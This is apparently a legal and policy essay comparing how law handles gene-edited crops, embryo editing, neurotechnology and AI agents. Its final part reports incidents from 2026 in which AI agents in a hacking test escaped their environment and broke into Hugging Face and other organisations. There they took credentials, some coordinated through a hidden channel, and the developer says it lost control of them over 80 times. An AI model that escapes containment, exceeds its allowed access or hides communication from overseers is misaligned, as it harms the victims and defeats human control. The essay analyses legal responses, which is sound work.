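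In practice the method still mattered. The Department of Agriculture's power came from laws on plant pests, so it regulated an engineered plant if the developer had used DNA from a pest, typically a bacterium that breeders use to carry genes into plant cells. In 2011 the company Scotts produced a lawn grass that survived the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had used no pest DNA, so the department decided that it had no authority over the grass. If Scotts had used the bacterium, the same trait would have needed approval. This is an old rule applying to the wrong things, one of the four problems that Bennett Moses describes.

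The same gap made it easy to bring gene-edited plants to market, since editing often leaves no foreign DNA behind. In 2016 the department said it would not regulate a mushroom edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. Oil from edited soybeans went on sale in 2019 and edited salad greens in 2023. A 2020 rule formally exempted many edited plants, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024 because the department had not properly justified the exemptions, and the older rules returned. Relying on old statutes has let developers move quickly, but they could not always be sure which rules would apply.

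The EU chose the opposite principle. Its 2001 directive on GMOs applies to plants whose genes have been changed in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. It exempts older methods that had produced crops for decades, such as using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer ways of causing mutations. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same risk assessment, authorisation and tracing as plants with genes from other species.

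The ruling followed the text, but it produced strange results. A breeder could irradiate seeds, cause thousands of unknown mutations, keep a useful one and face no GMO duties, while a breeder who made only the useful change with CRISPR would need authorisation. A laboratory might be unable to tell the two plants apart.

### The EU's second attempt

In 2019 the Council asked the European Commission to study the problem, and in 2021 the Commission concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for edited plants. In July 2023 it proposed a new law, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the GMO rules until then. The new rules will apply almost exactly ten years after the judgment whose effect they undo.

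The European Parliament and Council's regulation *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. National authorities check this against limits on the size of the genetic changes, their number within each protein-coding sequence, and their total number, with a higher total allowed for plants that carry more copies of their genome. Plants that pass are exempt from the GMO rules. All other edited plants fall into category 2. The GMO rules still apply to them and to plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a move towards judging edited plants by their final genetic make-up.

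| Wheat plant | EU before July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful mutation caused by radiation | No GMO duties | No GMO duties | No biotechnology review |
| Same mutation made with CRISPR | Full GMO authorisation | No GMO duties once an authority confirms category 1 | Usually no review by the Department of Agriculture |
| Herbicide tolerance made with CRISPR | Full GMO authorisation | GMO rules | Usually no review of the plant, only of the herbicide |
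| Gene added from a bacterium | Full GMO authorisation | Full GMO authorisation | Review if the developer used a plant pest |

The herbicide row shows that the EU has not fully given up its old principle. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides can never enter category 1, because careless use of the herbicide produces resistant weeds. According to the regulation's preamble, this happens whatever the breeding technique, yet herbicide-tolerant plants created with radiation remain exempt, which they would not be under a neutral rule.

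Critics object for other reasons. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Food from category 1 plants will not carry a GMO label, although the seed will be labelled as category 1. Some farmers also fear patents, which the regulation permits with safeguards. These concerns about market power and choice are reasonable, but they are not about safety, and strict GMO authorisation would be an indirect way to address them.

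American consumers got new products years earlier than Europeans, but the government let one herbicide-tolerant grass through because its maker had not used a particular tool. European consumers kept labels and prior checks, but European farmers had no edited crops to grow. The EU has now accepted that many edited plants carry risks comparable to those of ordinary ones, so most of the delay gave little protection. Drafters should avoid defining a special law by a technique so broadly that it also covers safer successors. Dickinson could fairly cite EU GMO law as an example of a special law hardening, though his objection has so far fitted the AI Act less well.

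### Where the comparison with AI holds

The dispute between process and product rules has a close parallel in AI. A compute threshold is a process rule, because it depends on how a developer made the model. The cyberattack test in the American executive order on frontier models is closer to a product rule. A compute threshold can treat two equally capable models differently, much as a process rule for crops can treat two identical wheat plants differently because one was made with radiation and the other with CRISPR.

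But plants are much easier than AI models to judge by the product. An inspector can sequence a plant's DNA, count the changes and compare them with a published limit. Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights, so someone has to test it, and the tests may miss an ability that users later find. A process rule can therefore make sense for AI as a way to choose which models to test, even if it would be hard to defend for wheat.

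The embryo cases support banning specific acts. China's criminal offence and the EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent both followed a scandal, and both were easy to write because lawmakers could describe what they wanted to forbid. This would not work for a goal as vague as preventing dangerous AI. The cases also support confidential reporting, because people inside an AI company, like the scientists who knew about the twins, may be the only ones who see a problem in time.

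Other features of embryo editing do not carry over to AI. Only fertility clinics can turn an edited embryo into a baby, and most countries already supervise them. Most uses of AI don't depend on a similar small group of supervised institutions, although training a frontier model comes closer because few companies have the enormous computing power it needs. A pregnancy also takes nine months and produces a child whose DNA investigators can examine, whereas a company can train a model, copy it and use it internally without outsiders knowing.

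Biology and medicine also have a culture of ethics review, in which hospitals, funders and journals expect a committee to approve research on people before it begins. This is why He Jiankui needed to forge an approval document. AI developers usually need no outside permission to train a model. A WHO statement could influence Russian officials partly because they already had the power to refuse permission, whereas a similar statement about AI would reach many governments that have no such power.

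A ten-year halt to embryo editing would deny a treatment to a small number of couples, many of whom could use donated eggs or sperm, while a halt to AI development would affect medicine, software and most other work. Doctors also cannot remove an edit from a child born with it, whereas a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers. Both differences make a flat ban easier to justify for embryo editing than for most AI. The second difference disappears once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

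## Neurotechnology: new rights, new standards and old privacy law

Neurotechnology is harder to regulate than the implanting of edited embryos, which lawmakers could define exactly, because people worry mostly about what others might learn from it. The term covers devices that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system. Some are medical implants, such as the electrodes that ease the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Others are consumer products, such as headbands that record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Their makers often promise better sleep or concentration.

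Medical device law already covers the safety of implants. Calls for special rules came mainly from the fear that employers, advertisers or governments would use neurotechnology to find out what people think and feel.

No device can read thoughts directly. Software guesses a mental state from patterns that often accompany it. Suppose a brain signal appears in 80 per cent of people who are stressed and 30 per cent of people who are not, and that 200 of a headband's 1,000 users are stressed. The signal will appear in 160 stressed users and 240 calm ones, so if the headband reports stress whenever it finds the signal, 60 per cent of those reports will be wrong. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, points out that such guesses can do harm whether they are right or wrong. Somebody could lose a job over a wrong guess or have a secret or weakness exposed by a right one.

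### The OECD's standard for neurotechnology

In December 2019 the OECD adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, the first international standard in the field. Its nine principles include assessing safety, encouraging public debate, protecting personal brain data and watching for misuse. By 2024, 39 countries had adhered to it, according to the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024). Adhering is a political commitment, so nobody can sue over a breach.

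There is some evidence that governments have acted on the OECD recommendation. In 2022 the French research ministry adopted a charter on neurotechnology, written with companies, researchers and patient groups, and by March 2024 it had 34 signatories. Other examples in the OECD's toolkit are weaker evidence, such as a Norwegian neuroscience prize that dates from 2005 and the ordinary regulation of medical devices. The OECD meant the toolkit to give governments ideas, not to measure compliance. Science|Business's finding that the recommendation had led mostly to more guidelines still seems fair.

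### Chile and the Emotiv headset

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires the legislature to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, who co-sponsored the amendment as a senator, later brought the first case under it.

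In March 2022 Girardi received an Insight, an EEG headset sold by the American company Emotiv. He accepted the terms and conditions and recorded his brain activity. Because he had the free licence, he could not export the recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. He asked the courts to make Emotiv change its privacy policy, stop selling the headset in Chile until it did, and delete his data. Emotiv replied that he had consented, that he could have asked for deletion but never did, and that the risks he listed were hypothetical. It also said that the data it used for research were anonymised, so they counted as statistics and Chile's privacy law did not cover them.

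In August 2023 the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. It held that Emotiv had violated two rights in Article 19 of the constitution, the right to physical and mental integrity and the right to privacy. Both rights predate the 2021 amendment, but the amendment added text to the paragraph on integrity, and the Court called that text a direct mandate to protect people.

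Much of the Court's reasoning came from ordinary legislation. Chile's law on research with human subjects requires specific consent for each study, and the Court held that customers do not give that consent by accepting a product's terms. It also noted that the headset lacked a customs certificate. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

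That order gave one user a remedy but did not result in a regulator overseeing the headset. The health authority had already told the lower court that the headset did not need its approval. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, it reached much the same conclusion in 2024 because Emotiv did not sell the headset for diagnosis or treatment. A bill to implement the amendment might settle who is responsible, but it was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. The Court also did not decide how the law should treat a score that software calculates from brain signals, such as a rating of the wearer's attention.

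Lawmakers elsewhere have nonetheless imitated the amendment. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul adopted a similar one in 2023, and legislators in Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay have introduced bills, according to the review *Mental privacy*.

### The dispute over neurorights

The Chilean amendment came out of a campaign for "neurorights", new human rights that would protect the brain and mind. The best-known academic case for them is *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), by the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno. They proposed four rights:

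- cognitive liberty, the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it;
- mental privacy, which would protect people from having others read their brain data without consent;
- mental integrity, which would protect people from harmful interference with their brains;
- psychological continuity, which would protect people's sense of who they are from changes they did not agree to.

Ienca and Andorno argued that existing rights dated from a time when nobody could access a person's mind without some cooperation. People can choose what to say but may be unable to hold back a brain signal. International declarations on genetics had already set a precedent by adding specific protections, such as a right not to know one's own test results, to general human rights.

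In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), the Hamburg legal scholar Christoph Bublitz mainly objected to a list of rights proposed by the campaign led by the Columbia neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, including rights to free will and to fair access to mental enhancement. Bublitz thought the proposals would add to the inflation of human rights, in which each new right makes the others count for less. He also thought they treated the brain as special without good reason. International law already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity. Bublitz wanted lawyers to work out what these existing rights require.

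Supporters of new rights can answer that the old ones are too vague to give courts or companies much guidance on EEG headsets. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino add that data protection law deals with separate items of data and neglects what someone can infer from them. They compare brain data with genetic data, which lawyers treated as sensitive before European legislation classified it that way.

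The point about inference is a good one, but it applies equally to shopping records and social media posts, so it supports better privacy law more than a right limited to the brain. The comparison with genetics supports both sides, because lawyers first protected genetic data by interpreting existing law, as Bublitz would prefer.

The Emotiv case doesn't settle the dispute. Stanford Law School notes that some commentators think ordinary privacy and data protection law could have supported much of the result. However, the lower court could apply the same laws and ruled for Emotiv. The new text may have made the Supreme Court more willing to act, but it could not give the health authority powers over a product that was not a medical device. Legislators still have to pass an implementing law, whether the right is old or new.

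### Neural data in American privacy laws

Several American states took the more modest step of adding neural data to existing privacy laws. Colorado was first, in 2024, followed by California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont. In mid-2026 a Delaware bill was awaiting the governor's signature (Pluribus News, *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*, 2026). Both parties have supported these laws. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored Colorado's, and Republicans introduced and signed Montana's (LexisNexis, *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*).

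This approach is quick because the privacy law already has an enforcer, definitions and duties. The legislature only has to say what neural data are, which has proved surprisingly difficult. The nervous system is involved in almost everything the body does, including typing. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, shows how each of the first four states drew the line in a different place:

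- Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, to identify people. Companies rarely do that, so the law may cover very little.
- California covers measurements of the whole nervous system but excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information". The stricter rules for sensitive data apply only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about a person.
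- Montana excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate and the widening of the pupils. It also put the rules into a law on genetic privacy, and may by accident have limited them to companies that handle genetic data.
- Connecticut covers only the brain and spinal cord, and scientists may be unable to separate those signals cleanly from the rest of the nervous system.

State attorneys general enforce most neural data laws. Bills introduced in Illinois and Vermont in early 2026 would also let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). No state seems to have brought a public case over neural data yet. These laws are new, and the definitions in the Colorado and Montana statutes may leave attorneys general few companies to pursue.

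### UNESCO's move from devices to inferences

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In November 2025 its member states adopted a separate Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Like the OECD's recommendation, it is not binding.

Many of its provisions are what one would expect in a neurotechnology standard. Employers should use such devices only with workers' voluntary consent, which workers should be able to withdraw at any time. Schools should not use them to improve the performance of healthy children. States should prohibit their use for marketing to people who are asleep, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

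But the Recommendation also covers data from sources other than neurotechnology. A guide from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and Britain gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. They count when someone can use them to infer a mental state, because they raise similar ethical and human rights issues. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) already listed typing patterns, voice analysis, gait and facial emotion recognition, and stated that these were not neurotechnology.

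To protect people's minds, the drafters had little choice but to look beyond brain signals. AI can find signs of mood or personality in other data, and companies would turn to that data if the rule covered only brain signals. Horiuchi cites a study in which two of OpenAI's language models estimated people's personalities from up to 200 of each person's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's descriptions of themselves, so they accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in those descriptions. That is weak evidence about any individual, but an employer could still use it to sort job applications.

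Suppose four apps each give users a stress score based on a different kind of data. The table shows which rules on neurotechnology or neural data would cover each app.

| Source of the score | OECD (2019) | UNESCO (2025) | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headband | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart rate from a wristband | Probably not | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
| Facial expressions on a phone camera | No | Yes | No | No |
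| Wording of the user's messages | No | Yes, on Horiuchi's reading | No | No |

Ordinary privacy law can still apply to all four, but the state amendments give extra protection to the headband's user and not to someone who gets the same score from a phone camera.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, although its drafters started from AI. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data (data about the body or behaviour, such as faces and voices) and exclude analysis of written text. The ban therefore stops an employer from using AI to look for anger in workers' faces but not in their emails, though other EU law may still forbid the latter.

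The wider scope has drawbacks. UNESCO now has two recommendations that apply to the same emotion recognition software, one because it is AI and one because of what it infers. A government also has to decide when heart rate data "allow" an inference about someone's mind, since almost any data might. The neurotechnology recommendation has no test for this and no remedy for people whose data a company misuses.

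UNESCO has promised tools to help governments carry out the Recommendation, including a method for assessing a country's readiness. After only a year, there is little evidence of what governments will do with them. Inside Privacy suggests that regulators could cite the text when they enforce existing privacy law, and says that UNESCO's AI recommendation partly inspired the AI Act. However, the Commission proposed the Act seven months before UNESCO adopted that recommendation, so any influence must have come while the recommendation was being drafted or during later negotiations on the Act.

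### Drawing the line around a function

Horiuchi tries to supply the missing test, which would apply when three conditions hold:

1. Technology produces or substantially shapes a score, label, profile or similar output.
2. Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is mentally disposed.
3. The output can be linked to an identifiable person.

A chatbot that answers a question about blood thinners does not meet the second condition. But if its maker records that the user seems anxious and impulsive and sells that label to an insurer, all three conditions are met, even if the label is inaccurate. Calling it an "engagement score" would not change this, because the test depends on how people actually use the output.

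Under this scheme, the kind of device would matter only once a practice is covered. The strictness of the duties would then depend on features such as whether the person would lose something important by refusing, whether the output affects a major decision, and whether the device is inside the body. An implant would bring extra duties on surgical safety and removal that would be irrelevant to text. Horiuchi would presume a system unlawful if it reads people's mental states and substantially alters their treatment or choices without their consent or an independent human decision.

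The rival view Horiuchi treats as most serious is that legislatures should regulate harmful acts, such as manipulating people or rejecting job applicants because of a personality score, instead of categories of data. That would be simpler, and Horiuchi agrees that it should take priority wherever lawmakers can define the act directly. But a score can pass through several companies before anyone uses it against somebody. Rules on how companies make and share scores would give people a chance to correct or delete one before that happens. How much these rules would add in practice is unknown, since no government has tried Horiuchi's scheme, and its thresholds are provisional.

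Experience with neurotechnology suggests that a rule limited to one technology works poorly when other technologies can cause the same harm. Legislators then have to keep widening the definition or accept that companies will switch to technologies it doesn't cover. A rule based on function avoids this problem but is harder to enforce. An inspector can see an electrode, but needs a company's documents, and perhaps its software, to find out whether a number in its data represents somebody's mood.

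Once smaller AI models can do what worries legislators about the largest ones, a compute threshold will have the same weakness as a privacy law that covers headbands but not phone cameras.

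## AI agents and laws that look for human intent

Whether someone has broken the law often depends on what that person knew or intended. For example, a diner who takes a stranger's coat is a thief if she knew it wasn't hers, but only careless if she thought it was. Such laws are hard to apply to AI agents because an agent can do something that looks like a crime although nobody meant it to, as hundreds of agents did together in July 2026.

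### The break-in at Hugging Face

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, but it intended them to stay inside a closed test environment. The models got out on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face's live systems two days later. Nobody had told them to do this. The test gave them hacking problems to solve, and they inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions.

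The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to the law firm HSF Kramer, which compared the two companies' accounts, the agents reached some internal datasets and a number of credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI, which says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

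The known damage was limited, but *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that a person who had done the same things would almost certainly have faced criminal charges. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached.

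### Why a prosecution would be difficult

The obvious American statute to consider is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its main offences require intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, and under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Although critics have complained for years that the Act is too broad, it is probably too narrow to cover this case.

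Cohen and colleagues see a possible way round this. One provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a model with strong hacking skills, without its usual filters, in an environment that had any link to the outside. But recklessness in that provision applies to the damage, and the prosecutor would still have trouble showing that the access was intentional.

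The precedents they cite have the same limit, because in both cases the defendant deliberately sent software into other people's machines, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay where they were. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause any damage. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's systems.

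Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company has learned that one test run in 1,000 ends in a break-in. If it does 5,000 runs a month, the chance of a month without a break-in is less than 1 per cent. Criminal lawyers often treat people as knowing that something will happen if they are practically certain of it. A prosecutor would therefore want the court to consider the whole month, while the company would want it to consider a single run.

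Under current practice, the company would have the stronger argument. A car manufacturer can be practically certain that some of its cars will kill someone, but prosecutors don't charge it with murder. Kajunju's point does more to show that a company was reckless or negligent than that it knowingly entered a particular computer.

British law has much the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who knowingly do an unauthorised act that impairs a computer, even if they are only reckless about the impairment. It also covers "causing an act to be done", which could include setting an agent to work. But HSF Kramer doubts that section 3 would apply if the human did not know the agent would interact with anyone else's computer. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous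 AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that Parliament may have to decide whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be an offence.

### Rules that do not depend on the attacker

Breach-notification laws don't depend on the attacker's intent, so they apply whether the attacker is a person or a program. The GDPR and its British counterpart define a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it, and they expressly include accidents. If a breach puts people at risk, the organisation normally has 72 hours from learning of it to notify a regulator. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, even if no personal data are involved.

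These duties fall on the organisation that suffered the attack, and they begin only when it notices. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, as Cohen and colleagues report, so they could not have notified anyone before Anthropic found the intrusions.

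A negligence claim would also work in the ordinary way. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so the court would examine the people and companies around it, including how they designed the test and which safeguards they left out. Negligence also covers mistakes that are not reckless. OpenAI removed filters on purpose, whereas Anthropic blamed its incidents on a configuration error and had told its models that they had no internet access, but a victim could sue over either.

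But negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not recover income they lost when residents moved away. Hugging Face would do better to argue that the agents damaged its systems and that its costs came from repairing them.

Under vicarious liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them properly. Hacking a rival to improve sales figures is more closely connected to an employee's work than hacking a former husband. The agents' conduct fits this rule fairly well, since they broke in to do better at a task OpenAI had set them.

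The difficulty is that software is not an employee. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. The Workday case does not help much, because the agent there was a software company, and a legal agent is a person or organisation that acts for another. A court would also have to decide how an AI agent could commit a wrong, since the law measures wrongs by what a reasonable person would do. HSF Kramer regards the question as untested.

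### How the AI laws fared

The EU's AI Act requires the developer, which usually knows more than the victim about what its model did, to report "serious incidents". Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on its consequences, such as injury, serious damage to property, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The break-in involved a few internal datasets and some stolen credentials, which may or may not qualify. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it calls for a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission could not impose fines until three weeks after the attack.

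Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's was in force in July. It requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that some of the agents' behaviour qualified, because about 1,200 of them communicated through a hidden channel, according to a later lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get test answers, which is far from causing mass casualties. The incident probably fell below the reporting threshold, as Toner implied in criticising these policies.

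This result is awkward for supporters of AI-specific law. California's legislature wrote the statute with AI systems that evade control in mind, but it set the reporting threshold so high that when such systems attacked another company, the developer probably had no duty to report the attack.

### Investigations and lawsuits

State officials first used their general powers. In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

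More incidents emerged in the meantime. Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of code, in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. They had also taken data from Australian government websites.

The first lawsuit came from a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than from Hugging Face or a government. LASST sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation, and is not asking for damages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

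LASST was not a victim of the attack, so it has to explain why it can sue. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and says the incident forced it to divert staff and money. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST's larger problem is again proving knowledge. California's anti-hacking statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The complaint alleges that people at OpenAI caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

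Wilful blindness generally means that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so poor monitoring is not enough. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A court could find that monitoring inadequate without finding that anyone had deliberately avoided learning the facts.

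### California's ban on blaming the AI

LASST also cites AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law applies only to AI, but it creates no regulatory agency and imposes no duties before harm occurs.

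AB 316 changes less than it appears to. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and the plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim. In LASST's case, that includes knowledge, so OpenAI does not need to plead that its agents acted alone. It can say that LASST has not proved that anyone at the company knew. AB 316 would do more in a negligence case, where a company might otherwise argue that its agent acted independently and that nobody is to blame.

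Courts may not have needed AB 316 to reject the defense that an AI system acted on its own. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had given a grieving customer wrong information about a discount, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument under ordinary negligence principles and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. AB 316 settles the question in California, so plaintiffs there don't have to argue it.

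### The state's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court as LASST. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as safety. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, which would violate the Unfair Competition Law. The state had a new statute on frontier models but based its case on these two general laws, and its power to sue over nuisances dates from 1872.

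A nuisance claim changes what the state has to prove OpenAI knew. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. They could be liable without knowing which children it would poison. If the same reasoning applies here, the state must show that OpenAI knew its testing was hazardous, but not that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

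On that point, the complaint says that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. These are allegations, though the figure of 80 comes from the company.

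Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending nuisance law to new problems. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI was not selling anything when its agents attacked Hugging Face, which might help California.

The penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, an order to give up profits and an injunction. If a court decided that OpenAI had misled 100,000 people and counted each person as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, but it would be $25,000 if the court instead counted ten misleading statements.

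OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta give that claim some support. But if every major laboratory has the problem, the state has a reason to write a rule for all of them, and a lawsuit against one company cannot directly create such a rule.

No court has decided either case, and no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone. In the table, "failed" includes problems that a court could still resolve in the plaintiff's favour.

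| Law | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime (US and UK) | Clearly forbids a person to do the same things | Nobody at OpenAI intended the entry |
| Breach notification | Same duties whoever the attacker is | Binds the victim, which has to notice first |
| Negligence | Covers careless testing | Untested, and may exclude purely financial losses |
| Vicarious liability | Would not require proof that OpenAI was careless | Software is not an employee |
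| Nuisance and unfair competition (California) | State sued about four months after the attack | Courts may not extend nuisance to AI testing |
| AB 316 (California) | Stops OpenAI from blaming its agents | Does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew |
| EU AI Act | Puts the duty to report on the developer | Depends on how serious the consequences were |
| State laws on frontier models | Cover AI that escapes control | Incident was probably below California's threshold, and the others were not in force |

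### Agents that buy things

Most agents do more routine work, such as booking trains or ordering printer ink. Contracts normally depend on what people agreed to, but American lawmakers provided for automated ordering long before chatbots. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to make a binding contract even if no person has read the terms. Its drafters wrote in their official comments that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the act's definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A federal statute of 2000 takes a similar approach, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

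These laws settle whether there is a contract, but they are less clear about mistakes. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to buy ten ink cartridges and it buys a thousand. The 1999 Act lets people undo some mistakes that they make themselves when dealing with another company's program, but it does not clearly cover mistakes made by a buyer's own agent. The manager may then have to rely on the older rule that a buyer can escape a contract if the seller knew of the mistake. If the seller is also a program, someone has to decide what it means for the seller to know.

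In 2020, Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when a computer program makes a trade. A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had caused a trading program owned by B2C2 to sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the prices were a mistake. Because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances, the court looked at what its author had known and intended when he wrote it, and ruled for B2C2. That approach suits a program whose author wrote every rule, but it works poorly for an AI agent, because the developer did not specify the agent's decisions and the agent may respond differently to the same offer twice.

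A court has already applied computer crime law to a shopping agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said it had told Perplexity to stop and that the agent was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the state's equivalent, reasoning that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A 2016 ruling had already held that users' consent did not protect a company once Facebook had told it to keep out. The appeals court put the injunction on hold later in March.

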